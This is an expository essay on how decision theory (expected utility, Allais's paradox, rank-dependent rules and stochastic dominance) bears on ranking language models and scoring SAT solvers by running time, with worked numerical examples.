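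Expected utility theory thus allows any attitude to risk in pounds or points, but it requires neutrality about risk in utility. A certain outcome with a utility of 5 is always as good as a gamble with an expected utility of 5. An evaluator who takes logarithms of scores before averaging is therefore averse to risk in raw points, perhaps without intending to be. Squaring has the opposite effect, which is why it put the more variable model B ahead of A.

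The utility curve can't always match how cautious people are. Matthew Rabin showed that ordinary caution about small sums implies absurd caution about large ones if the utility of money has to explain both. In Stefánsson's example, a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any level of wealth. An expected-utility maximiser who does this must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, because each refusal implies that a dollar is worth slightly less to them when they are slightly richer. These reductions compound until extra dollars are worth almost nothing.

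### Is a benchmark score a utility?

The theorem derives utilities from preferences. Evaluators of AI models usually start with scores instead, and the theorem doesn't imply that a benchmark's raw score is anyone's utility. A person whose utility was the raw score would be indifferent between a model that scores 50 on every run and one that scores 0 or 100 with equal chance. A user who asks for several drafts and keeps the best one would probably prefer the variable model, while someone who leaves the model to work unattended might prefer the steady one. Both users can satisfy all the axioms, with utilities that are different functions of the same score.

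For the same reason, the theorem gives no reason to prefer raw scores to their logarithms. If the logarithm of the score is the user's utility, the evaluator should average logarithms, and averaging raw scores will sometimes pick the wrong model. The theorem implies only that the raw score and its logarithm can't both be that user's utility if the user can be offered any lottery. To decide between them, the evaluator needs to know something about which gambles the user would accept.

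Even a real person's utilities may reveal less about their values than the name suggests. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the spacing of their utilities had any normative significance, and Savage warned against confusing these utilities with the older idea of utility in situations without risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first but cares a lot about being sure of getting some coffee. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two, so expected utility theory gives both a concave utility function, even though only the first drinker gets less from a second cup. Similarly, the fruit lover's 0.75 may partly reflect a dislike of gambling.

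Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. If utilities only summarize preferences, the two coffee drinkers pose no problem, because their preferences in this case are the same. But if utilities are supposed to measure how strongly people want things, the theory describes the second drinker wrongly.

### Allais's objection

The best-known challenge to expected utility dates from a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage was there to present his version of the theory, in which the probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. The table shows a version of these choices, with prizes taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, which decides the prize.

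| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice because they don't want to risk getting nothing. In the second, they take the riskier option because they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

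No utilities can produce both preferences. We can set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of $1 million to 1, and call the utility of $5 million v. Preferring the safe option in the first choice means that 1 is greater than 0.89 + 0.1v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring the riskier option in the second means that 0.1v is greater than 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. No value of v meets both conditions, so Allais's objection is to averaging utilities at all, rather than to any particular spacing between them.

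The preferences violate independence. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, so under independence they should not affect your choice. The remaining columns are identical in the two choices, so anyone who takes the safe option in one should take the safer option in the other.

Savage initially chose as many others do, but later changed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, argue that his reasoning was coherent and shows how someone can reason their way into satisfying an axiom. But they deny that it supports the common view in behavioural economics that researchers can identify and counteract errors in other people's preferences. Someone else could understand the same table and keep both original preferences.

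Another reply is that the table misdescribes the outcomes. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million may bring regret, which would make the $0 in the first choice worse than the $0 in the second. With separate utilities for "$0" and "$0 with regret", the two preferences no longer conflict. But someone could excuse any violation by redescribing the outcomes, which would leave the axioms with no content. This reply also makes results harder to score, because the value of a result now depends on what else could have happened, and no function of the result alone can express that.

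Defenders of independence also argue that people who violate it won't stick to their own plans. Suppose you learn that your ticket is between 1 and 11 before you have to choose. In both problems you would then face the same choice, between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Whichever you prefer, it conflicts with one of your two original preferences. Critics of independence can answer that a sensible person makes a plan and keeps to it, but they have to explain why someone should follow a plan he or she no longer prefers.

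Stefánsson reports that most economists still accept expected utility as the standard of rational choice, even if they use other theories to predict behaviour. Philosophers are more likely than economists to think that Allais's preferences are rational and require a different theory.

### Which changes survive under other rules

Allais proposed adding a measure of riskiness to expected utility, based partly on the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). If the rule is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, shifts and positive rescaling still preserve choices. A shift doesn't change the standard deviation, and rescaling multiplies both terms by the same positive number.

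If a rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, rescaling the scores can change which option it ranks higher. Suppose the multiple is 0.02. An even chance of 0 or 12 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 36, so it gets 5.28 and ranks above a certain 5. If we multiply all scores by 10, the mean becomes 60 but the variance becomes 3,600. The gamble then gets −12 and ranks below a certain 50.

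Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (2013) is a rank-dependent theory, which means that the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best. A lottery that gives a score h with probability p and a lower score l otherwise has the value l + r(p)(h − l), where the risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement. With more than two outcomes, we start with the worst score and add each step up to the next score, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that next score.

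This rule can produce Allais's preferences. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the safe option in the first choice is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

Positive affine transformations also preserve choices under rank-dependent rules. In *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (2001), the weights on the outcomes are never negative and always sum to one. A positive affine transformation keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the weights don't change, and every lottery's value undergoes the same transformation as the scores.

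If r rises smoothly, shifts and positive rescaling are also the only safe transformations. The proof from indifference changes only in that getting b for certain now equals a gamble between a and c when r(p), instead of p, is (b − a)/(c − a). A transformation f that preserves this tie must still put the point (b, f(b)) on the straight line between (a, f(a)) and (c, f(c)).

The argument fails if r jumps straight from 0 to 1. If the jump comes only when p reaches 1, the rule depends only on the worst outcome, as minimax does. If it comes at p = 1/2, the rule depends on the median. With any such jump, no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as b, so there is no tie to preserve, and every increasing transformation preserves choices. *Interval scalability of rank-dependent utility* (2011) treats both expected utility and rules based on a quantile, such as the median, as special cases of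 rank-dependent utility. It also cites a 1985 result by Luce and Narens that, for lotteries with two outcomes, rank-dependent utility is the most general model in which utilities form an interval scale. With more outcomes, that conclusion requires extra conditions.

Shifts can change choices when the decision rule weighs gains and losses differently. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses weigh more. If losses count double and the reference point is zero, an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 6 is worth (10 − 12)/2 = −1, so the person prefers to stay at zero. If we add 6 to every result but leave the reference point at zero, the gamble becomes an even chance of 16 or 0 and is worth 8. Staying put is worth only 6, so the person now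 gambles. Multiplying every result by a positive number wouldn't change the choice, but a shift is sure to preserve choices only if the reference point moves by the same amount.

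## When is the order of outcomes enough even though they are random?

If one option is at least as likely as another to reach each score level, its average score is at least as high, however the levels are spaced. Economists call this relation stochastic dominance, and researchers have begun to use it to rank language models. Changing the spacing can reverse a choice only if each option is more likely than the other to reach some score level.

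### First-order stochastic dominance

Suppose an evaluator grades each answer as wrong, partly correct or correct. The table shows how often three models get each grade.

| Model | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| L | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| M | 10% | 70% | 20% | 90% |

K is more likely than L to be at least partly correct, and also more likely to be fully correct. K therefore first-order stochastically dominates L. In general, option A dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to exceed every threshold, and more likely for some threshold. Textbooks usually state this with the cumulative distribution function F(t), which is the probability of a score of t or less. A dominates B if F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t, with a strict inequality somewhere, so the better option has the lower curve. (For running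 times, where lower is better, the inequality turns round.)

To see why the spacing doesn't matter here, let the three grades have scores w, p and c, from worst to best. Every answer earns at least w. Answers that are at least partly correct earn an extra p − w, and correct answers earn a further c − p. The expected scores are therefore

K: w + 0.8(p − w) + 0.5(c − p)

L: w + 0.7(p − w) + 0.3(c − p)

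K is ahead by 0.1(p − w) + 0.2(c − p). Both differences are positive under any increasing scoring, so K is always ahead. The same argument works for any number of grades. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) relies on the same level-by-level comparison in a theorem about test-time scaling, which means using extra computation while a model answers.

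The converse also holds. If B is more likely than A to exceed some threshold, we can give everything above it a score near 1 and everything else a score near 0. Each option's expected score is then close to its chance of exceeding the threshold, so B has the higher expected score. A therefore has at least as high an expected score as B under every increasing transformation exactly when A is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) credit this theorem to Hadar and Russell (1969) in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Clipping can produce a tie, because it can make scores equal across the only range where A had an advantage. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the strict version, in which every strictly increasing transformation gives A a strictly higher expected score if A dominates B and the expectations exist.

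Neither L nor M dominates the other. M is more often at least partly correct, but L is more often fully correct, so their cumulative curves cross. M's expected score exceeds L's by 0.2(p − w) − 0.1(c − p), which is positive only if the step from partly to fully correct is less than twice the step from wrong to partly correct. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, M has the higher expected score, 1.1 to 1.0. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, L does, 1.6 to 1.5.

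If two models have the same number of equally likely runs, we can sort each model's scores and compare worst with worst, second worst with second worst, and so on. One model dominates if its score is never lower in these comparisons and is higher in at least one. In the example at the start, model A scored 40, 50 and 60, and model B scored 10, 45 and 80. A's score is higher in the first two comparisons and lower in the third, so neither model dominates, and squaring the scores could put B ahead.

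Dominance compares sorted scores, so the dominant model can lose on most questions. Suppose one model scores 20, 30 and 10 on three questions, and another scores 11, 21 and 31. The second model dominates because its lowest, middle and highest scores are each one point higher than the first model's, but it scores lower on two of the three questions.

Someone who rejects expected utility for Allais's reasons can still accept dominance. Rank-dependent rules never give an increase in score less weight because it is more likely, so an option that is at least as likely as another to reach each score level gets at least as high a value. Wu and colleagues also state a converse in which the scores stay fixed and only the weighting of probabilities varies. If A's value is at least as high as B's under every such weighting, A is at least as likely as B to exceed each threshold.

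### Second-order dominance

Models A and B become comparable if we allow only increasing transformations that are concave, such as the square root or the logarithm. One option second-order stochastically dominates another if its expected score is at least as high under all of these. With equally likely runs, we can test this by adding up each model's scores from the worst upwards:

| Total of | Model A | Model B |
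|---|---|---|
| Worst run | 40 | 10 |
| Two worst runs | 90 | 55 |
| All three runs | 150 | 135 |

A is ahead in every row, so it second-order dominates B. This is why taking logarithms kept A in first place. Squaring the scores and raising every score below 50 to 50 are both convex changes, which second-order dominance doesn't cover. Both put B ahead.

Another way to understand the test is to cap all scores at the same level and compare the means. With a cap of 50, A's mean is 46.7 and B's is 35. A second-order dominates B exactly when A's capped mean is at least as high as B's for every cap. On a finite set of scores, any increasing concave transformation is a constant plus a sum of capped scores with positive weights, so an option that does at least as well under every cap also does at least as well under the transformation.

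First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but only first-order dominance still holds after every increasing change of scores. If we square all the scores, the running totals become 1,600, 4,100 and 7,700 for A, and 100, 2,125 and 8,525 for B. A no longer second-order dominates B, because its last total is lower. An evaluator who relies on second-order dominance has to believe that each extra point is worth no more than the points below it.

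A decision rule can still choose a dominated option even if shifting scores or rescaling them by a positive factor never changes its choices. One example is choosing the option with the highest mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is close to what Allais proposed. Suppose one option always scores 0, and another scores 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second option can't do worse than the first, but it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Its mean minus one standard deviation is −2, so the rule chooses the certain 0. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) lists measures of risk that avoid this problem. One is the average shortfall below the mean, which is 0.9 for the second option. Subtracting that from the mean leaves 0.1, so the rule chooses the second option.

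### Approximate dominance

The main practical objection to dominance is that it leaves many pairs unranked, sometimes for trivial reasons. Suppose two models' scores are normally distributed, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, the other with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Neither model dominates, because their cumulative curves cross at −100, and below that level the first model has slightly more probability because its scores vary more. The chance of either model scoring that low is far too small to matter.

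Approximate dominance, which Leshno and Levy proposed in 2002, allows small violations of dominance. The violation ratio is the share of the area between the two cumulative curves that lies on the wrong side. For equally likely runs, we can calculate it from the gaps between the two models' sorted scores at each rank. Model A is ahead of B by 30 and 5 points and behind by 20, so the ratio is 20/55, or 36%. A approximately dominates B if the evaluator tolerates a ratio of 40%, but not if the limit is 25%.

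This approach does not guarantee that the ranking stays the same under every increasing transformation. A transformation can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, and A stays ahead as long as its 35-point advantage remains larger than B's 20-point advantage after stretching. This is certain if the transformation's steepest slope is less than 1.75 times its shallowest, since 20 × 1.75 = 35. In general, for a violation ratio of ε, the limit is 1/ε − 1. Squaring is eight times as steep at 80 points as at 10, which is well above the limit for A and B.

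The violation ratio also depends on the spacing of the original scores. Squaring the scores raises the ratio of A over B from 36% to 59%. The more violation the evaluator tolerates, the closer the method comes to comparing means. At a tolerance of one half, the two methods are the same, because A's advantages over B outweigh its disadvantages exactly when A's mean is higher.

*Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) studies relations between first-order and second-order dominance. In the original version, the transformation's slope may fall by any amount as scores increase but may rise only by a limited factor. A stays ahead of B as long as the slope at any score is less than 1.75 times the slope at every lower score. Unlike approximate dominance, this rule covers every concave transformation, including logarithms, whose slope at 10 points is eight times the slope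 at 80.

Violations of dominance can also serve as a training signal. Wu and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert and infers what rewards the expert is pursuing. The usual methods look for rewards that give the expert at least as high an average total as the program's own behaviour. Wu and colleagues instead penalise the area between the two cumulative curves wherever the expert's lies above the program's. This compares whole distributions, so two reward distributions with the same mean can produce different penalties. But the area is measured in units of reward, so the penalty changes if those units are stretched unevenly.

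### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2023, ranked 12 language models by approximate dominance. They used 5,000 test prompts from Mix-Instruct, a dataset that gives an expected answer and each model's answer for every instruction. They scored how well each model's answer matched the expected one using eight automatic metrics, such as BLEU.

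Each answer's combined score was the geometric mean of its percentiles on the eight metrics (the eighth root of their product), with each percentile taken among all answers from all models. An increasing transformation of any single metric leaves these percentiles unchanged, so the metrics' units don't matter, but the percentiles do depend on which models are included. Their spacing also doesn't come from anyone's preferences. If one model second-order dominates another on them, it is better for someone who is averse to risk in percentiles, and there may be no such user.

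A single tolerance that ranks every pair of 12 models consistently is hard to find. Nitsure and colleagues therefore used a method they call relative dominance, which averages each model's violation ratio over all its rivals and puts the model with the lowest average first. They tested each pair at the 5% significance level, adjusted for the number of comparisons, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the answers 1,000 times. A model's final rank depended on how many of these tests it won.

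OpenAssistant came first under every method, but Flan-T5's rank varied widely. It was fifth or sixth by mean win rate (how often a model beats the others), eighth or eleventh by relative first-order dominance, and last by relative second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues attribute the difference to Flan-T5's many very poor answers, since a win rate counts how often a model loses but not how badly.

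As a check, they built another ranking from ChatGPT's judgements of which answers were better. The second-order ranking matched it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75, where 1 means identical orders. The win-rate ranking matched it less closely. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because they also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's judgements into a ranking. But Flan-T5 also came last when they used first-order dominance for that step, so its low position doesn't depend on this choice. The check doesn't test whether people would agree with ChatGPT.

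In a second experiment, they ranked five models by the toxicity of their completions for about 20,000 prompts. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts. Changing which text they scored affected the ranking more. Falcon 40B ranked fourth when they scored only its completions, and second when they scored each prompt and completion together.

Combining the metrics into one number before testing for dominance can hide how the metrics vary together. Suppose half of one model's answers are both accurate and polite, and the other half are neither. Each answer from a second model is either accurate or polite, with equal chance, but never both. Both models are accurate half the time and polite half the time, but a user who needs both qualities in the same answer will prefer the first model, and a user for whom either quality is enough will prefer the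 second.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares all the metrics together. With equal numbers of answers, one model dominates another if we can pair their answers so that the first model's answer in each pair is at least as good on every metric. Neither model in the example dominates, because an answer that is neither accurate nor polite can't match any of the other model's answers.

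Exact dominance of this kind doesn't change when each metric is given its own increasing transformation. But Rioux and colleagues use an approximate version that adds up the shortfalls across metrics, so multiplying one metric by ten gives it more influence. They tested it on the same 12 models with nine metrics and up to 5,000 prompts. Its ranking was closer to ChatGPT's than the rankings from two methods that combined the metrics first.

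Evaluators can also treat dominance as the default assumption. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with people on two tests of emotion recognition. The paper starts from the hypothesis that GPT-4o dominates, finds no significant evidence against it, and concludes that GPT-4o achieved dominance on both tests. This conclusion is too strong, because a small sample can miss a real violation. Nitsure and colleagues instead accept a model's advantage only if the data reject the opposite hypothesis.

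### When only some metrics have meaningful distances

Many evaluations combine a metric such as accuracy, where the size of a difference is meaningful, with a rating that gives only an order. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of information to compare classifiers, programs that sort data into categories.

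One classifier dominates another if its expected score is at least as high under every way of scoring results that meets two conditions. First, a result that is at least as good as another on every metric must score at least as high. Second, if one such improvement is at least as large as another on every metric where distances are meaningful, it must add at least as much to the score. A computer can check for dominance by solving a linear program to find the scoring least favourable to the first classifier. If that classifier's expected score is still at least as high as the other's, it dominates.

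If the distances between grades have no meaning, this generalised dominance reduces to first-order dominance. If the evaluator can compare all distances, the scores are fixed up to shifts and positive rescaling, and the method reduces to expected utility. Between these cases, partial knowledge can be enough to choose a model. For models L and M, suppose the evaluator knows only that going from wrong to partly correct is worth at least as much as going from partly correct to correct. M's lead of 0.2(p − w) − 0.1(c − p) is then always positive, so the evaluator can choose M without exact scores for the grades.

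Jansen and colleagues deliberately leave a pair of classifiers unranked if the available information doesn't settle their order. They can rank more pairs by requiring every improvement to add some minimum amount to the score, which rules out some scorings. Unlike with relative dominance, the result for one pair doesn't depend on which other classifiers are compared.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) applies generalised dominance to five decoding strategies, ways of choosing each next word from a language model's probabilities. It compares their texts with human-written ones, using one automatic measure and two human evaluations. The method keeps every option that no other option dominates. If several options remain, someone who needs a single winner has to decide how much each measure matters.

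### Choosing by a median or another quantile

An evaluator who wants to rank every option without relying on distances between scores can compare medians or other quantiles. The p-quantile of an option is the lowest score t for which the chance of scoring t or less is at least p, and the median is the quantile at p = 1/2. A continuous increasing transformation f turns every quantile q into f(q), so the options keep their order. If there are finitely many possible scores, f doesn't have to be continuous.

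The median can break this rule when the number of runs is even, because people often average the two middle scores. Runs of 0 and 10 then have a median of 5, which beats two runs of 4. Taking square roots of the scores changes the medians to 1.58 and 2, which reverses the order. Using the lower of the two middle scores avoids the problem.

The economist Christopher Chambers showed in 2009 that, under one further technical condition, quantiles are the only rules that give every distribution a value, respect first-order dominance, and change that value in step with every continuous increasing transformation of the scores. Part of the reason is that a lottery's value must be one of its own scores. Suppose a rule gave a lottery over 0 and 10 the value 5. Some continuous increasing transformation leaves 0 and 10 where they are but moves 5 to 6. The lottery wouldn't change, but its value would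 have to, which is impossible because the rule gives each lottery only one value.

Marzena Rostek (2010) started from preferences instead, as Savage did for expected utility, and found conditions under which a person chooses by a fixed quantile. The quantile reflects how cautious the person is. A low quantile emphasizes bad outcomes, and the lowest and highest correspond to choosing by the worst and best cases.

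A quantile depends on only one point of each distribution, so it may not reflect large differences elsewhere. A model that scores 51 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise has a higher median than one that always scores 50. Runs of 0, 50 and 100 have the same median as runs of 0, 50 and 60, although the first set dominates. When each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, models with 51% and 99% accuracy both have a median score of 1.

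### Best-of-n selection

A language model can produce different answers to the same prompt. In best-of-n selection, the system samples n answers, scores each with a separately trained reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves which of the sampled answers scores highest, whichever answers are sampled. The transformation can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the system never compares answers to different prompts.

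Some systems add up the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer and pick the answer with the highest total, which depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one sample answers 12 with a score of 0.9, and two samples answer 15 with scores of 0.5 each. The answer 15 wins by 1.0 to 0.9, but if we square the scores, which keeps their order, 12 wins by 0.81 to 0.5.

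The spacing between scores also matters if we use best-of-n scores to compare two models. Suppose two models score like the earlier options X (always 5) and Y (0 or 9 with equal chance). X has the higher mean, but with two samples each, Y has a 75% chance of at least one 9, so its expected best score is 6.75, which is higher than X's 5. If we relabel the 9 as 6, the order of the scores doesn't change, but Y's expected best score falls to 4.5, which is lower than X's.

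The expected best score among n answers is a rank-dependent value. If one answer reaches a certain level with probability p, at least one of n answers reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and this expression replaces the risk function r(p). It rises smoothly, so shifts and positive rescaling are again the only changes that are always safe. An evaluator who knows only the order of outcomes can compare median best scores instead. For n = 10, this means comparing the models' single answers at the 93rd percentile.

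If one model's answers are at least as likely as another's to reach each score level (first-order dominance), then the best of its n answers is too, so the spacing between levels doesn't matter for any n. Second-order dominance doesn't guarantee that the same model stays ahead when the system picks the best of n answers. For example, if X always scores 5 and Y is equally likely to score 0 or 9, X second-order dominates Y because its worst outcome is higher (5 against 0) and so is its total over the two equally likely outcomes (10 against 9). But when the system picks the best of two answers, Y averages 6.75 and X averages 5.

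## How can a solver competition derive its score from preferences over running times?

A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds true or false values for its variables that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. Solvers that work properly all give correct answers, so users choose between them by speed. But no known solver is fast on every formula, and one that takes a second on one formula may run for days on the next. A solver's running time on a new formula is therefore a lottery in which shorter times are better.

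Under the SAT Competition's current rules (*Competition Tracks*), each solver in the main track attempts 300 to 600 formulas, or instances, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The organisers rank solvers by PAR-2 score, a mean running time in which every unsolved instance counts as twice the limit, or 10,000 seconds. The factor of two looks arbitrary, and a different factor can change the ranking. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) adapts expected-utility theory so that organisers can derive the score from what users want.

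### Why the mean running time misleads

Suppose two algorithms each attempt the same 100 problems. Algorithm A solves 99 of them in one second each but runs for 10 days on the last one without solving it. Algorithm B runs for 10 days on every problem without solving any. Graham and colleagues expect most readers to strongly prefer A, but these facts don't determine which algorithm has the lower mean running time. If A needs 100 years for its last problem and B needs just over 10 days for each, A's mean is about a year and B's is just over 10 days. If a bug keeps the long runs from ever ending, both means are infinite, though A is still clearly more useful.

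The mean running time fails here because a long run can only do limited harm. A run that would take a thousand years is no worse for us than one that would take a trillion, because we would stop both and do something else. For example, a delivery company waiting for the best routes eventually has to send its drivers out with the routes it has.

### Six axioms for running times

Graham and colleagues describe a person who chooses between algorithms and has a time limit, which may itself be uncertain. A mixture of two algorithms is a program that picks one of them at random and runs it. The person's preferences should meet six conditions:

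- Transitivity and continuity: these are the same as before, with mixtures of algorithms in place of gambles.
- Monotonicity: if A is better than B, then a mixture of the two improves as it becomes more likely to run A.
- Independence: we can replace each possible running time with a gamble that is exactly as good under the same limit, and the algorithm as a whole stays exactly as good.
- Eagerness: an algorithm that always takes t seconds is at least as good as one that never takes less than t seconds.
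- Relevance: certainly solving the problem before the limit is strictly better than certainly failing to.

Eagerness and relevance are new, and the other four are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. We can find a run's utility in the same way as for the fruit, with an immediate answer as the best outcome and no answer as the worst. Suppose you have an hour, and an answer after 20 minutes is as good to you as an 80% chance of an immediate answer and a 20% chance of no answer after the full hour. A 20-minute run then has a utility of 0.8.

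By independence, an algorithm that takes 20 minutes on half of the instances and fails on the rest is as good as a 40% chance of an immediate answer. This chance is the algorithm's expected utility, and by monotonicity the algorithm with the highest chance is best.

By the theorem, the utility is 1 for an immediate answer, never rises as the running time increases, stays above zero until the time limit and is zero from then on. As in the general theorem, any other utility that represents the same preferences is a positive affine transformation of this one. The axioms don't determine the shape of the curve between 1 and 0, so the user chooses it.

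Allais's objection to independence applies here too. Graham and colleagues reply that people often violate independence to avoid terrible outcomes, and that someone running a solver can avoid these by stopping it, whereas an investor can't cancel a loss that has already happened. This answers only part of the objection, because many people take Allais's certain million because it is certain, and a user could likewise give special weight to a solver that is sure to finish before a deadline.

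### From a user's circumstances to a utility

In the simplest case, the user knows the time limit, pays nothing for computing time and is equally happy with an answer at any time before the limit. The utility is then 1 if the solver finishes before the limit and 0 otherwise. A solver's expected utility is its chance of finishing in time, so the organisers should count solved instances.

Another user pays *a* dollars per second of computing and earns *v* dollars from a solution. A run that succeeds after *t* seconds earns *v* − *at*, and a run that reaches the time limit *k* without a solution loses *ak*. If we shift and rescale these amounts so that an immediate answer is worth 1 and a failure 0, a successful run has a utility of (*v* + *a*(*k* − *t*))/(*v* + *ak*). For example, if a solution earns $10, computing costs $1 per hour and the limit is 10 hours, an answer after five hours has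 a utility of 15/20 = 0.75. An answer just before the limit has a utility of 0.5.

A third user pays nothing for time but doesn't know the time limit. The utility of a run that takes t seconds is then the probability that the limit is later than t. If the limit is equally likely to fall at any moment up to k, this probability is 1 − t/k, a straight line. If the user knows only that the average limit is k, Graham and colleagues recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond what the user knows. It gives an exponential utility, e^(−t/k). With an average limit of one hour, a 10-minute run is worth 0.85 and a two-hour run 0.14.

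These curves can rank two simple solvers differently. Suppose one solver always takes 50 minutes, and another solves 40% of instances at once and never solves the rest. The second is worth 0.40 under all three curves. The first is worth 1 under a step at one hour, 0.17 under a straight line that reaches zero at one hour, and 0.43 under the exponential with an average limit of one hour. So the 50-minute solver is better for users with the step or the exponential, but worse for the user with the straight line.

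A bounded utility is also easier to estimate than a mean running time. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) point out in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that an algorithm that has finished quickly on every instance so far might still take so long on the next one that its mean running time is enormous. Very long runs have almost no effect on expected utility, because their utility is close to zero however long they last. A bound in their earlier paper implies that, with the exponential curve and an average limit of one hour, 666 runs, each capped at three hours, are enough to estimate a solver's expected utility to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

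### What penalised averages assume

PAR-2 belongs to a family of scores, PAR(c, k), in which a solved instance counts as its running time t and an unsolved one as c times the limit k. Lower scores are better. Dividing the score by ck and subtracting the result from 1 gives

u(t) = 1 − t/(ck) if the solver finishes before k, and 0 otherwise.

Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) note in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that ranking solvers by the mean of this utility gives the same order as ranking them by PAR(c, k).

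With c = 1, the score is the capped mean, which counts an unsolved run as if it had finished exactly at the limit. Graham and colleagues argue in their first paper that this makes no sense. The capped mean ranks solvers as the paying user's utility does when v = 0, so it describes someone who pays for computing time and gains nothing from the answer. The argument is right for a user who pays for time and has a known limit. But the capped mean's utility, 1 − t/k, also describes a user whose computing time is free and whose limit is equally likely to fall at any moment up to k. That user may care a lot about solving the problem. The capped mean also satisfies all six axioms, so calling it a logical contradiction, as the paper does, is an overstatement.

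The same two interpretations apply to larger values of c. For a user who pays for computing time, PAR(c, k) is the right score if a solution is worth as much as (c − 1)k seconds of computing. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solution is therefore worth 5,000 seconds of computing under PAR-2 and 45,000 under PAR-10. For a user who doesn't pay for it, PAR-2 is the right score if the user has an even chance of getting the full 5,000 seconds and the limit is otherwise equally likely to fall at any earlier moment.

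Changing c keeps outcomes in the same order, because faster runs still beat slower ones and unsolved runs still come last. But the change isn't affine, because it moves the scores of unsolved runs without changing the differences between solved runs. Changing k isn't affine either, because it also turns some solved runs into failures. Suppose solver R takes 4,000 seconds on each of two instances, while solver S solves one in 100 seconds and never solves the other.

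| Score | Solver R | Solver S | Better solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped mean, limit 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,550 | S |
| PAR-2, limit 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,050 | R |
| PAR-2, limit 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,050 | S |

A longer limit can lower a solver's penalised running time. With c = 2, a run that needs 1,100 seconds counts as 2,000 seconds under a limit of 1,000, but as 1,100 under a limit of 1,200.

Some contests rank solvers by the number of instances solved and use running time only to break ties. This rule violates continuity. A solver that always takes 100 seconds is worse than one that always answers at once, but better than any mixture of instant answers and failures, because even a tiny chance of failure lowers the expected number of solved instances. So no mixture is exactly as good as the 100-second solver, and no utility can represent the rule for every possible solver. On a fixed set of n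 instances, though, PAR(c, k) gives the same ranking if c is at least n, because saving time cannot then make up for an unsolved instance.

The percentage improvement in a PAR score depends on where the scale has its zero. Under the 2026 rules of SMT-COMP (2026), a contest for a related kind of solver, a program derived from another one can win only if it improves on the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, lowering the mean PAR-2 score from 1,000 to 900 would be just enough. The equivalent utilities are 0.90 and 0.91, an improvement of about 1%, although both scales always rank the two programs the same way.

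### How much the choice matters in practice

The organisers of the SAT Competition (2009) wrote that whether a solver's speed can make up for failing on an instance "certainly depends on the user's applications and expectations". They tried several scores on results from 2007. On one set of 201 instances, the solver minisat solved 71 and a version of the solver SATzilla solved 69. When the organisers added up running times and a penalty for each unsolved instance, minisat came first with all four penalties they tried. When they added up logarithms of running times instead, SATzilla came first with the smallest penalty and minisat with the largest. The solver TTS solved only 37 instances but scored highest under the "purse" scoring of earlier contests, which also rewarded solvers for instances that others couldn't solve.

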